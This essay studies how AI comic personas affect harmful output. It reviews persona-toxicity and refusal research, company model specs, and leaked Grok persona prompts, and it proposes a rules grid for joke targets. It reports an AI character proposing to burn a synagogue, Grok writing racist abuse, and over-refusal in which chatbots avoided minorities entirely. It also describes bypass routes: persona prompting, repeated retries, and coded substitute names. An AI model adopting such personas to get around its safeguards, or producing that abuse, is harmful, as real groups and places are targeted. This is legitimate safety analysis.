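Facebook's removal of the two-buttons cartoon shows a drawback of strict moderation, because the rule it applied was meant to protect Armenians and the post probably defended them. Automated filters can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which hate speech detectors suppressed posts by drag queens and by people writing in African-American English. These groups often use words among themselves that would be insults from an outsider, and a filter that checks only the words can't distinguish the two uses.

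The same researchers, from Google DeepMind, ran three-hour workshops in 2023 with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. The comedians spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then filled in questionnaires and discussed the results. Most enjoyed the session but took no pride in the material. On an index of how well a tool supports creativity, the models averaged 54.6 out of 100, where 50 counts as mediocre. Participants compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

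Participants blamed the safety filtering for some of this. The models refused to write material about certain groups, sometimes including the comedian's own, but wrote about more conventional subjects. The comedians called this censorship and said it reinforced the majority's point of view by leaving minorities out.

That is a real drawback, but the study doesn't show how much of the blandness came from the filters. It didn't compare filtered models with unfiltered ones, and a model trained to produce plausible text may write predictable jokes even without filters. Mirowski and colleagues had also expected complaints about censorship and raised the subject in the discussions. On the other hand, they recruited people who were open to AI, so comedians in general might have been harsher.

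The findings describe the models of 2023. In July 2024, however, the psychologists Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz reported that people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, including short comic insults, as funnier on average than jokes by ordinary members of the public. This was one of the models the comedians had used, so its filters did not stop it from amusing people, though being funnier than amateurs is a lower standard than satisfying professional comedians.

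The comedians wanted help with jokes about their own lives, which a model that avoids the subject of minorities doesn't provide. Grok has since shown that a company can release a model that refuses far less, but the racist abuse it wrote on request in "vulgar" posts doesn't give comedians that help either.

### Factors that recur

The BBC, Ofcom, the Oversight Board and the platforms use different rules, but several considerations come up repeatedly:

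- Whether the joke urges violence or only offends. The BBC and Ofcom ruled on these separately, and the platforms have stricter rules for threats.
- What the joke is against. Mocking conduct, power or a hateful idea gets more room than mocking a group or somebody's misfortune.
- Whether a real person is the target, and whether that person agreed to it.
- What the audience expected. This helped Brand more with Ofcom than with the BBC's own unit, and it does little for a post that strangers will come across.
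- Whether the joke itself shows that it is one. Brand's disclaimer did this and so did the sweating flag, but a label elsewhere in an app doesn't.
- What is happening outside the joke, such as a run of acid attacks. Meta likewise considers recent violence against a group when someone attacks its beliefs or institutions.

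## How far playing a character raises a model's harmful output

The developer of a comic character has to estimate in advance how many bad jokes it will produce, whereas broadcasters and platforms judge jokes already made. Researchers have used several measures since 2023. Some score how rude a model's replies are. Others report its harmful output rate, the share of test replies that break a stated content rule, or its over-refusals, which are refusals of requests the rule allows. Most find that playing a character makes a model less safe, but the effect ranges from almost nothing to a tenfold increase or more.

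### Rudeness scores

The best-known early result comes from *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), in which Ameet Deshpande and colleagues tested the ChatGPT of early 2023. They gave the model 90 characters, one at a time, telling it to speak exactly like the person named, and asked for remarks about 123 subjects, including genders and races. With some characters, the replies were up to six times as toxic as with none. The increase depended heavily on the character, and the replies were harsher about some groups than others. OpenAI replaced that model long ago, so the figure does not describe current models, but other researchers still use the study's design.

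Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, applied it to Qwen, Ernie, DeepSeek and Hunyuan. They translated its characters into Chinese, including blunt ones such as "a nasty person", and left out those they considered controversial or inappropriate in China. They then asked each model to say something about 240 social groups, in six wordings that ranged from "something good" to "something toxic", which produced more than 1.4 million texts. Google's Perspective API, an automatic scorer, scored each text from 0 to 1 for how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable it was. For every group and wording, the researchers divided the score with a character by the score without one.

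The four models differed widely in the ratio of their score in character to their score without one. When Qwen played a hateful person and had to say something toxic, the median ratio was about 9.4. DeepSeek's ratio exceeded 10 for a nasty person, even with milder wordings. Hunyuan's ratio typically stayed between 1 and 1.3. Ernie's exceeded 40 when a dreadful person had to say something good, but its score without a character was close to zero, so even a mildly rude reply produced a large ratio.

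Hunyuan was steady, but it initially refused nearly half of all the prompts. When the researchers sent the same prompt up to ten times, its refusal rate fell to a little over 30 per cent, and the other three models followed the same pattern. Each attempt was a fresh conversation, so earlier attempts couldn't have influenced later ones. The rate probably fell because a prompt counted as refused only if the model refused it every time, but a user who keeps trying also needs only one attempt to succeed.

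The models refused most often when the target was a group defined by sexual orientation, disability, race or religion, and seldom when it was defined by age or social class. Some of the worst replies were about people whom few safety teams would think to protect. Playing a nasty person, DeepSeek scored 0.92 for replies about younger sisters and 0.86 for those about middle-school pupils, and Qwen scored 0.72 for those about rural people. Grok's excuse that football fans "aren't protected" describes a similar gap.

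These scores measure rudeness, which a foul-mouthed character is supposed to have. Bad Rudi's synagogue reply was barely rude, so such a scorer might rate it below a routine insult to the user. A developer who relied on these scores could end up with a character that is more polite but still proposes arson.

### Why a description changes the replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, given all the text so far. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, write the probability of a reply y to a request q as π(y | q), where the bar means "given". When a description of a character, p, comes before the same request, the model is continuing a different text, and the probability becomes π(y | p, q).

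A character's description makes that character's typical words more probable. Each word the model picks also influences the next, so a reply that opens with a battle cry will probably continue in the same spirit. This matters for safety because refusals usually begin in the first few words. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, cite earlier research showing that ordinary safety training mostly changes those opening words, making "I cannot" more likely. A character that greets every suggestion with an eager "Let's" has already passed the point where a refusal would normally start. That may be part of why Bad Rudi could disapprove of Nazis and still agree to burn down a synagogue.

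Researchers can also observe the change inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Pang and colleagues note that character traits correspond to identifiable directions in the space of these numbers. To find the direction for malice, a researcher can have the model answer the same questions twice, once with instructions to be malicious and once with instructions to be kind, then subtract the average activations of the kind answers from those of the malicious ones.

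Anthropic used this method in its 2025 work on "persona vectors". Adding the arrow to a model's activations made its replies more malicious, and measuring how far the activations already lay along the arrow helped predict a malicious reply before the model wrote it. In 2026 Anthropic researchers compared many characters and found that the characters differed most in how close they were to the model's usual helpful assistant. The researchers called this direction the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model away from the assistant's end made it more willing to take on other identities, and keeping it near that end made its behaviour more stable.

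Playing a comic character deliberately moves a model away from the assistant role, in which it learned much of what it knows about safety. But making a model vulgar need not make it malicious. The developer of a rude panda character has to hope that the two traits are separate, or at least that training can separate them.

### Characters in long conversations

Many tests of characters look at a single reply. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds, longer than almost all conversations real users have. Seven models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters. Some were comic, including Michael Scott, the clueless manager in *The Office*, and Juno MacGuff, the sarcastic teenager in *Juno*. In some conversations an interviewer asked about the character's life,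 and in others a user wanted help with everyday tasks such as recipes. The researchers inserted the same test questions at ten points, starting before the first round, to see how the answers changed.

The safety test mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that resemble them. "How do I kill a python script?", for example, is a harmless question about stopping a computer program, but it resembles "How do I kill my neighbor?" At the start, models playing a character answered more of the harmful questions than the same models without one, but also refused more of the harmless ones. The characters seem to have made the models worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, since merely loosening their restraints should have reduced refusals of harmless questions.

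As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful questions, approaching the plain model's refusal rate, and the characters became less distinct. By the end, about 41 per cent fewer word patterns distinguished the characters' replies from the plain model's. The researchers suggest that the character description at the top has less influence as the conversation grows. The characters faded faster when users wanted help with tasks. In the interviews, however, the models also refused more harmless questions, especially about public or fictional people. Gemini, playing Juno, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, while the plain model said she lived in Toontown.

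A developer can't rely on this fading for safety, because a panda that turns into a polite assistant after an hour is a broken product. Fixing it, for instance by repeating the character's description, could bring back the early risk along with the voice. Characters also don't always drift towards the assistant; Good Rudi drifted towards the adult companions.

The count of harmful answers also includes some jokes that dodge the request, because the language model judging the replies treated any reply without an explicit refusal as an answer. When a user asked how to "snipe" a local politician, one model playing Michael Scott explained that this meant exposing him, and rambled about his lack of connection with the people. The reply works as comedy, but under the judge's rule it counts as compliance. It is unclear how much of the measured increase comes from dodges like this.

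Even respectable characters can affect how readily a model complies with unsafe requests. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had six models play pairs of colleagues, such as a school principal and a teacher, and made one ask the other for something unsafe. The models complied 2 to 3.7 percentage points more often when the person asking had the higher rank. For GPT-5 the rate rose from 5.2 to 7.4 per cent. The effect is small, and one of the "unsafe" requests was for a dirty joke, which a comic character ought to be able to tell. Still, a panda character that plays the user's henchman might be slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests than one that treats the user as an idiot.

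Some evidence suggests that characters flatter users less. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 275 characters to 13 small models and measured how often they agreed with a user's stated opinion. In nine of the models, the characters agreed less on average than the plain model did. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.36 to 0.05, where 1 means agreeing every time. In the same nine models, characters with more agreeable personalities agreed with users more. A bad-tempered panda may therefore flatter users less than the standard assistant does. But the study measured agreement with opinions, whereas Bad Rudi's problem was joining in a plan.

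### The cost of training a character into a model

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained a separate copy of Llama 3 8B, another small Meta model, to play each of 95 characters. The original model refused 98.5 per cent of a standard set of 520 harmful prompts, while the trained copies refused 74.8 per cent on average. The title refers to Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful tone served to justify harmful actions in one of the paper's examples.

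The results varied widely between characters. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5 per cent of the harmful prompts. Gaston, the vain hunter in *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7 per cent, Stephen Hawking 88.9 per cent and Queen Catherine 94 per cent. Even the queen was less safe than the original model, which fits earlier findings that further training on harmless material can weaken a model's safeguards. The much larger drops in refusals for Krueger and Gaston probably come from the characters themselves. Gaston's result should worry comedy writers more than Krueger's, because Gaston is a buffoon as well as a villain.

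Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, trained a model on about 25,000 exchanges and raised the share spoken by villains in steps from zero to half. As the share rose, the model got better at role-play and did steadily worse on tests about offensive language and bias. Those tests are multiple-choice, though, so they measure whether a model can recognise an unacceptable answer and give only indirect evidence of what it would write.

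Tang and colleagues argue that the danger comes from a match between the character and the request, which they call risk coupling. The Joker is most likely to say something harmful when the user raises a subject from his own story, such as bombs. Almost any proposed outing is such a subject for a panda that dreams of anarchy. The researchers also found that, in the activations of a model they had trained, risky and safe inputs were mixed together in the early layers and formed separate clusters only in the deeper ones. They concluded that such risks don't show in the style or grammar of the request. Silberling's suggestion of a synagogue also looked harmless.

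Shah and colleagues credit Tang and colleagues with finding that villainous characters increase harmful output by 62 per cent. Tang and colleagues' paper does not contain that figure, so developers should not rely on the number.

### Models that make poor villains

Researchers at Tencent and Sun Yat-sen University found what looks like the opposite problem in *Too Good to be Bad* (2025). They scored models' portrayals of characters ranging from virtuous to villainous, and the portrayals became less faithful as the characters' morals got worse. Neurohive's *Which AI Can Play a Villain* gives average scores of 3.21 out of 5 for heroes and 2.61 for villains. The models struggled most with deceit, manipulation and selfishness, and often replaced a schemer's cunning with crude aggression. A model's quality as an ordinary chatbot poorly predicted how well it played villains.

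This doesn't contradict the other studies, because a model that plays Iago badly can still give dangerous advice in character. For comedy, the crude aggression may be the most important finding. A good comic rogue depends on bluff, vanity and transparent lies, which are close to the traits that safety training suppresses. If a model can't produce them, it may fall back on insults and threats, which are easier to write and more likely to hurt someone. Making the character generally more cautious could then make it less funny without making it much safer.

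### Training that keeps safety constant

Several groups have tried to train models that can play a character without losing their safeguards. Zhao and colleagues begin by scoring each line of the character's training dialogue. The first score measures how much more probable the line becomes when the model has instructions to play the character:

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and π_ref is the original model without instructions. The researchers calculate a second score in the same way for a model that also has instructions to behave unsafely. If the second score is higher, they flag the line as reflecting misbehaviour more than characterisation. They then train on all the dialogue but penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour on the flagged lines. Gaston's flagged lines tended to be his more abrasive and exaggerated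 ones.

In a test with ten characters, this method raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts from 76.4 to 92.5 per cent without making the role-play worse. Applying the penalty to randomly chosen lines raised it to 87.3 per cent, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on some of the data, and the rest from choosing the right lines.

Tang and colleagues train the model to write two numbers before each reply, one for fidelity to the character and one for safety. It learns to favour safety when the combination of character and request is dangerous. In one example, a user asks the Joker whether he has any limits. After ordinary role-play training, he scoffs at the idea. After the new training, he says that he won't hurt children, then warns the user not to think him any less dangerous. A comic character could also state a limit without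 breaking character. But the researchers selected this example, and the model's safety scores remained far from perfect.

People also use characters to get past a model's safeguards, and Li and colleagues designed their training to withstand this. They hold that a character may change the style of a reply but should not change how likely the reply is to be safe. When a request is harmful, the training penalises the model if its answer in character departs from a fixed example, which is the model's own answer without a character. The model also trains on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and on ordinary helpful answers to discourage it from refusing everything.

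The table compares each method with its starting point. The first two rows start from a model with ordinary role-play training, and the last two from a standard model given hostile characters. The rows use different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Method and model | Safety, before and after | Role-play score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on flagged lines, Llama 3 8B | Refused 76.4% → 92.5% of harmful prompts | 26.6 → 26.9 |
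| Two numbers before each reply, Llama 3 8B | Safety test score 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| Same safety with and without a character, Qwen2.5 7B | Gave harmful answers to 60.1% → 5.4% | 2.83 → 2.82 |
| Same safety with and without a character, Llama 3.1 8B | Gave harmful answers to 30.2% → 5.2% | 2.69 → 2.63 |

Li and colleagues' results are impressive, and they tested the models on characters that were not in the training. But over-refusals rose from 5.4 to 9.1 per cent for Qwen and from 12.8 to 17.9 per cent for Llama. The penalty also accounts for only a small part of the gain, because training without it reduced harmful answers to 9.9 and 7.2 per cent. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from more conventional safety training if the examples include characters.

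This training may also hurt the comedy, since the panda might drop its character at every refusal. The fixed example is the plain assistant's answer, so the model probably learns to refuse in the assistant's voice. The role-play scores would not measure this because they come from harmless conversations.

Pang and colleagues instead train the model to play an inherently safe character, who is honest, kind and polite and never offends anyone. They report that this resists unfamiliar attacks better than ordinary refusal training does, and leads to fewer refusals of harmless requests. Such a character would suit a bank, but not a role like Bad Rudi. The same technique might produce a vulgar character with firm scruples, though the researchers didn't try it.

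### Comic characters and real targets

None of these experiments compared how a comic character treats real and invented targets. The 240 social groups in the Chinese study all exist, so its scores can't show whether the models would have treated imaginary people differently. The standard sets of harmful prompts are mostly requests that a model should refuse. A model could refuse all of them and still propose setting fire to a synagogue when a user makes a harmless suggestion, such as going on an outing.

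The closest thing to a comparison is the question about Minnie Mouse's address. The plain model recognised that a cartoon mouse has no privacy to protect, but the same model playing Juno did not. That mistake was harmless, and a single example proves little. But if playing a character does make a model worse at keeping fiction and reality apart, it could also make the opposite mistake and treat a real synagogue as fictional.

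The experiments also don't show which part of a comic character raises harmful output. A prompt for a rude panda typically describes an animal, asks for jokes and permits swearing. Any of these could raise the rate on its own, but the studies described here didn't test a request for humour or profanity without a character. xAI's account of the "MechaHitler" episode suggests that such a test would be worthwhile, since the company blamed instructions about tone, giving offence and keeping people engaged, none of which described a character.

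The percentages may not apply to current products, because the training experiments used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and commercial chatbots usually run on much larger models. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the gap between the same model with and without a character narrowed as models grew, but it remained significant even for Gemini. The developer of a comic character can make the missing comparison by suggesting a trip to the Temple of the Moon Weasels and then a trip to a synagogue, each with the character switched on and then off.

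## Deciding which targets and which acts are off limits

Someone has to decide how a comic character should treat real targets before anyone can test whether it does. The company that supplies the model makes part of that decision. A small firm that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic also takes on that company's rules, and can change only the ones the company allows.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

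OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the root rules, which have the highest authority. Developers and users can change many of the lower rules, and context alone can override the weakest ones, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

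On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. A suggested trip to a synagogue is one such situation. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. The update retires most of the style guidance, which suits a rude character. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) records that the update also defines care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Those people could include the ones the joke is about.

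The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that the ranking of instructions was fundamentally unchanged and that the two versions were similar in practice. He disliked one change: the new explanation of what root rules are for puts less weight on preventing physical harm and more on privacy and obeying the law.

The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) has several examples that bear on comedy, though later revisions may have changed some of the wording. Its root rules ban hateful content about protected groups, including insults, and any praise for violent extremism, even with a disclaimer. The rule on hateful content allows critical, analytical and educational uses but doesn't mention satire, whereas Meta's rules for Facebook posts explicitly exempt it.

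Ordinary rudeness comes much lower in the ranking. The model should avoid "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless someone explicitly asks for it. In one example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for a roast, and the approved reply includes the line "your hairline is receding faster than a calculus student's will to live". Refusing him would break the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that a request to be roasted should generally outrank the policy against abuse.

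But the abuse rule protects "individuals", and the user is the one who can lift it. A professor who asks to be roasted is consenting for himself, whereas a user who asks for a roast of his colleague is consenting on her behalf. In a similar example in the Spec, a user grumbles that a colleague types slowly, and the model is supposed to respond with sympathy, not sarcasm about the colleague. That user hasn't asked for sarcasm, but if he had, a literal reading of the rule would allow it, as long as the model avoided protected characteristics and broke no other rule. The same reading might not have stopped Grok's post about Diogo Jota, since footballers who have died aren't a protected group.

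The Spec gives significant weight to a user's stated intent in requests involving violence. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should answer 4/3 π cubic metres. If he says he is building the bomb and needs to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse to do the same calculation. It should never question him about his intentions in order to decide. A comic character therefore doesn't have to refuse whenever a user mentions a bomb, but it can't ignore a stated plan to build one.

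The Spec also forbids encouraging crime, but it isn't clear how that applies to a cartoon animal shouting "Let's steal a yacht!" Taken literally, the ban would rule out most comedy about criminals.

### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour and sets firm rules only for a few especially dangerous cases. A business that builds on Claude may give it another name and personality. The constitution compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same in every part, and says it should drop a role used to get around those values. A separate usage policy forbids customers to use Claude to incite violence, promote hatred or harass people. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI does, so comedy writers have fewer worked examples to go by.

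xAI's acceptable use policy is short, and broadly tells users to do as they like if they obey the law, harm nobody and respect the company's guardrails. The system prompts that xAI has published for Grok since 2025 are more specific. A version from late that year told the model not to help people who were clearly trying to commit crimes, and not to give overly realistic or specific help with crime during role-play. That is a good test for lock-picking instructions. It doesn't catch Bad Rudi's synagogue line, which contained no method at all, or the post about the Munich air disaster, which had nothing to do with committing a crime.

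In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The standards allowed chatbots to demean people on the basis of protected characteristics, prohibiting only dehumanising language, and gave a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people as an example of an acceptable response. A chatbot could also make a false claim about a living person if it added that the claim was untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed passages that allowed romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them.

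All four companies restrict material connected with violence, though xAI's prompt mainly covers practical help and Meta's passages on violence concerned images. They differ most over contempt for protected groups. OpenAI bans it at the highest level and Anthropic forbids customers to promote hatred, while Meta's document permitted much of it and xAI's prompt hardly restricted offensive language. None of the four says what a comic character should do when a user replaces an imaginary temple with a real one.

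A developer could let the model decide which targets and acts are off limits. OpenAI argues for written rules because a model sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's situation or what will happen to the reply. Rules also make behaviour more predictable and give people something definite to argue about. But they are of little use if they settle only obvious cases, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers.

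### A proposed grid

The grid below is a proposal that no company has adopted. It sorts jokes by their target and what they do to that target. "Cartoon harm" means a scheme that no listener could copy because it depends on something absurd.

| What the character does | Invented target | Generic class, such as "banks" | Powerful public person or institution | Private person, protected group or specific place |
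|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gently, and never a group as a whole |
| Degrades identity or the dead | Yes | Jobs and hobbies only | No | No |
| States a falsehood as fact | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wishes harm | Yes | Cartoon harm only | Cartoon harm only | No |
| Urges or plans harm | Yes | Cartoon harm only | Cartoon harm only | No |

If a line does two of these things, the stricter answer applies, and likewise if its target fits two columns.

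All of these acts are allowed against invented targets because there is no real person to insult, libel or frighten. For example, the character can spread any lie about an invented group such as the Moon Weasels.

A joke about a generic class, such as banks, doesn't single out any of its real members. The character may call bankers dull, since people choose their jobs. It may not make a believable false claim, because that can do damage without naming anyone. For example, a rumour that banks will freeze every account on Friday could make people rush to withdraw their money. A class defined by race, religion, sex or disability belongs in the last column, however loosely the joke refers to it, so "a synagogue" is treated the same as a named one.

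A character can mock powerful people and institutions without limit for what they do. An insult to a minister's sex or race is different because it also insults everyone else of that sex or race. Exaggeration that nobody could believe counts as mockery, not as a false statement of fact. The grid allows cartoon harm, such as a red panda's plot to depose the Pope, but not Jo Brand's joke about battery acid or Sebastian Hotz's regret that a gunman had missed Donald Trump. Neither comedian was convicted of a crime, but the grid is stricter than the law because a chatbot's developer knows much less about the audience than they did.

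Deciding who counts as powerful can be awkward. In one of OpenAI's privacy examples, the model gives out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number. The same distinction helps with jokes, which can be about her public role or her private life. Her transport policy belongs in the third column and her divorce usually in the fourth. Someone famous only for a viral clip, or for being the victim of a crime, is a private person.

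A neighbour, a religion and a railway station share the last column because the answers for them are nearly the same, though the reasons differ. A private person has no platform to reply from. Some people may already want to hurt members of a protected group. A listener can go to a specific place, so a powerful institution's headquarters also belongs in this column once the joke involves turning up and doing damage. The character can still make ordinary complaints about a place, such as that the station's coffee is bad.

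### Four things that make an answer stricter

The same words can be riskier in one conversation than in another, so the developer also has to consider the four circumstances below, which can make an answer stricter but never more lenient.

A method that would work in real life makes every cell in the bottom row a no, including the first. An arsonist can use instructions for a petrol bomb just as easily when the character recommends them for an invented target such as the Temple of the Moon Weasels.

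A user's comments can make a vague target specific. If the user mentions a grievance, a time or a nearby location, the character should be more careful, and if the user mentions two of these, it should end the joke. As in the bomb example, the character can respond to what the user has already said without cross-examining them.

If the reply will be public, the gentle teasing in the last column is no longer allowed. A joke about a flatmate's washing-up is harmless in a private chat but unkind on X, where her employer may find it.

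The character should tease a private person only if the user has already mentioned them, and even then the user's mention doesn't make an off-limits joke acceptable. The developer should also consider whether the user or the character introduced the harmful act. OpenAI similarly lets its models translate or tidy up some restricted material that the user has pasted in, but not add to it. In the Bad Rudi case, the panda character introduced the idea of burning a place the reporter had named.

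### Six cases

Suppose a user asks the character to steal a yacht from a pier that he names. Without the pier, this is cartoon crime against a generic class, although a bare "Let's steal a yacht!" only just qualifies and would be safer and funnier with an absurd plan attached. Naming the pier makes the target a specific place, so the model should refuse. This may seem fussy when the plan is absurd, but the model would otherwise have to guess how much each boat owner would mind, and the joke loses little if the yacht is moored at an invented place such as Port Custard. If the user then mentions what time the night guard goes home, moving the yacht to an invented port is no longer enough.

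A character can joke about robbing "a bank" with pigeons trained to fill in withdrawal slips. The joke is no longer acceptable if the user asks how to disable an alarm, because that method would work in a real robbery. It is also unacceptable if he says that the branch on his corner has repossessed his house and opens at nine. He hasn't named the branch, but he knows where it is and has given a grievance and a time. The character should then drop the robbery, though it could still be rude about overdraft fees when he is calmer.

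Proposing to damage a named synagogue or frighten the people in it is off limits, and so is wishing that somebody else would. The panda may still visit. It could arrive on the wrong day and blame the calendar, which makes only the panda look foolish. A character that refused to discuss synagogues at all would repeat the fault that professional comedians found in the chatbots of 2023, which protected minorities by leaving them out.

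The grid would rule out jokes that degrade the dead of Hillsborough or Munich. It would also rule out blaming Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough deaths, because that claim is false and people have believed it. A user who wants to insult a rival club could still mock its defending, transfer policy and away kit. Satire about the officials who blamed the supporters would be allowed too, since it targets the conduct of a powerful institution. Blocking the word "Hillsborough" would stop that satire along with the abuse.

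A head of government's policies are the easiest of the six to decide. Suppose a prime minister keeps missing her target for new homes. The panda could offer to meet it by Friday with a stack of cardboard boxes, counting each flap as a bedroom. That joke is allowed in public or in private, however crude the language. It would be off limits if the panda made up a plausible claim that a builder had bribed her, or started mocking her body.

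A user who asks to be roasted is a private person, so most of the last column would normally be off limits. His consent permits the parts that concern only him, which is the one exception to the rule that circumstances never make an answer more permissive. The character can mock his hair, his job and his taste in shoes. It shouldn't use slurs, even if he belongs to the group and asks for them. YouTube is more permissive about willing participants, but a slur also insults people who haven't consented, and OpenAI's root rule would forbid it anyway. The character can joke about his experiences as a deaf man or a Catholic if it doesn't treat deafness or Catholicism as contemptible. It should stop if he begins to agree with the insults in earnest.

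### Does the grid protect the powerful?

Satire needs real targets, and a rule written by a company's safety staff could easily protect the people that company would rather not annoy. The grid still allows the most valuable kind of satire, since a character may mock anything a powerful person does, by name and in public. Many jokes about a politician's appearance can also be rewritten as jokes about conduct. If a president boasts about his physique, for example, the character can mock the boast.

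The rule would still block some good satire. It would block *Hustler*'s parody of Jerry Falwell, one of the most important jokes in American law, if only because the parody degraded his mother, who was a private person. It would also block jokes that wish for a dictator's death, which people living under dictators have good reason to tell. A developer with such an audience might reasonably allow these jokes while still barring the character from urging anyone to act on them. Losing jokes like the *Hustler* parody is easier to accept, because magazines can still print them.

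A more serious danger is that the company will wrongly list its friends as off limits. Its chief executive and largest investors are powerful, so the character should treat them as it treats a prime minister. If it will mock every technology billionaire except its owner, the objection is correct about that product, regardless of its written rule.

### Can an invented name stand for a real one?

Users can also get around the grid by changing the names. Someone who asks for jokes about the Moon Weasels, and describes them as a people who wear skullcaps, rest on Saturdays and secretly run the banks, is still asking for antisemitic jokes. Under OpenAI's rules, disallowed content remains disallowed when it is disguised, such as by writing it backwards or in code. A comic character should likewise treat an invented target as real if a listener who had followed the conversation could identify the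 real one.

This can't mean that every fictional king stands for a real one. Allegory is an old and respectable way to criticise rulers, and any invented bank will resemble an existing one in most ways. When a joke mocks the powerful, the disguise makes no difference, because the grid also allows the same joke about the real target. The disguise matters only when the grid allows an act against an invented target but not against a real one. In those cases, the character should look for details that fit one real target and few others, or for a user who makes the connection himself, perhaps by adding that the temple is two streets from his flat.

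When the evidence is mixed about whether a target is real, a model should assume that it is, because treating a real synagogue as imaginary can produce another proposal to burn it down, while the opposite mistake spoils a joke. The new Model Spec has a similar default for actions rather than writing. Mowshowitz quotes a root rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. For a comic character, even an explicit assurance shouldn't be enough, because a user can say "it's only a story" about any real address.

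Some disguises will still get through. A group of users can agree elsewhere that "weasel" means their neighbours, then ask for weasel jokes that look innocent to the model and to anyone checking its replies. The developer could discover the code only from how people use the jokes afterwards.

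## Writing the character and its replies to real targets

Once a company has decided what its character may do to real targets, a writer has to create a character that follows that decision and is still funny. xAI's instructions for several of its characters, which became public in August 2025, describe their voices in detail but hardly mention targets.

### The exposed xAI prompts

404 Media found that Grok's website was exposing the system prompts for several characters, including a "crazy conspiracist" and an "unhinged comedian". The OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the first reports to 18 August.

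According to the published text, the conspiracist has theories "about anything and everything", spends its time on the message board 4chan and watches Infowars, an American conspiracy show. Most people would call the character a lunatic, but its instructions include "you sincerely believe you are correct". The text names no targets, but the character's favourite sources provide many. Infowars told its audience for years that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school was a hoax, and believers harassed the parents of murdered children. 404 Media reports that xAI also told the character to convince users that theories such as "a secret global cabal" are true, and antisemites have long told that story about Jews. Like Colbert's deadpan, the required sincerity removes any sign that the character is joking.

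Under the instructions quoted in MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More*, the comedian must come up with insane ideas, some of them obscene, and do "WHATEVER IT TAKES TO SURPRISE THE HUMAN". Surprise is a poor standard for a comic character because each joke has to go further than the last, and one of the easiest ways to do that is to break a taboo about real people. Social Media Today noted that xAI had not yet released either character.

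A different comedian prompt does forbid racist and sexist material and includes the line "Never encourage violence", according to Prompt Master's *xAI Grok System Prompts*, an unofficial guide. Either ban might have stopped the synagogue line. A second unofficial archive, *Grok Personas*, gives the same opening and style but not the limits. The prompt also lets the comedian roast "anyone mercilessly except for the user", which exempts the one person in the conversation who could agree to be roasted. Another line reads "Never apologize, never backpedal", which would make it hard for a model that followed it to stop when a joke went wrong.

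*Grok Companion Extracted Params*, a file that cyoungberg posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, contains what appears to be Bad Rudi's full prompt. The file is probably genuine, because it includes phrases that MediaPost quoted from Ani's instructions at the launch. The prompt calls the panda an "equal-opportunity offender" and sets no limit on targets. It has him sneer at the poor for not stealing a yacht, which is probably where his yacht scheme came from. One of its sample schemes is an obscene prank on a priest during confession, and when Silberling mentioned a synagogue, the panda offered to moon the rabbi. The prompt also tells him to take any idea and "run with it until it crashes and burns". The synagogue reply seems to follow these instructions faithfully. It is 21 words long, and the prompt's limit of 25 leaves little room to reconsider an idea.

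### Keeping the user engaged

The conspiracist prompt ends with an instruction to keep the human engaged "by asking follow up questions when appropriate". That is safe for a tutor, but a character who plots mayhem will tend to ask which building, when, and who else is coming, and the answers turn a vague target into a specific one. Grok's offer to write something more extreme about the Swiss finance minister came from a similar habit of prolonging the conversation.

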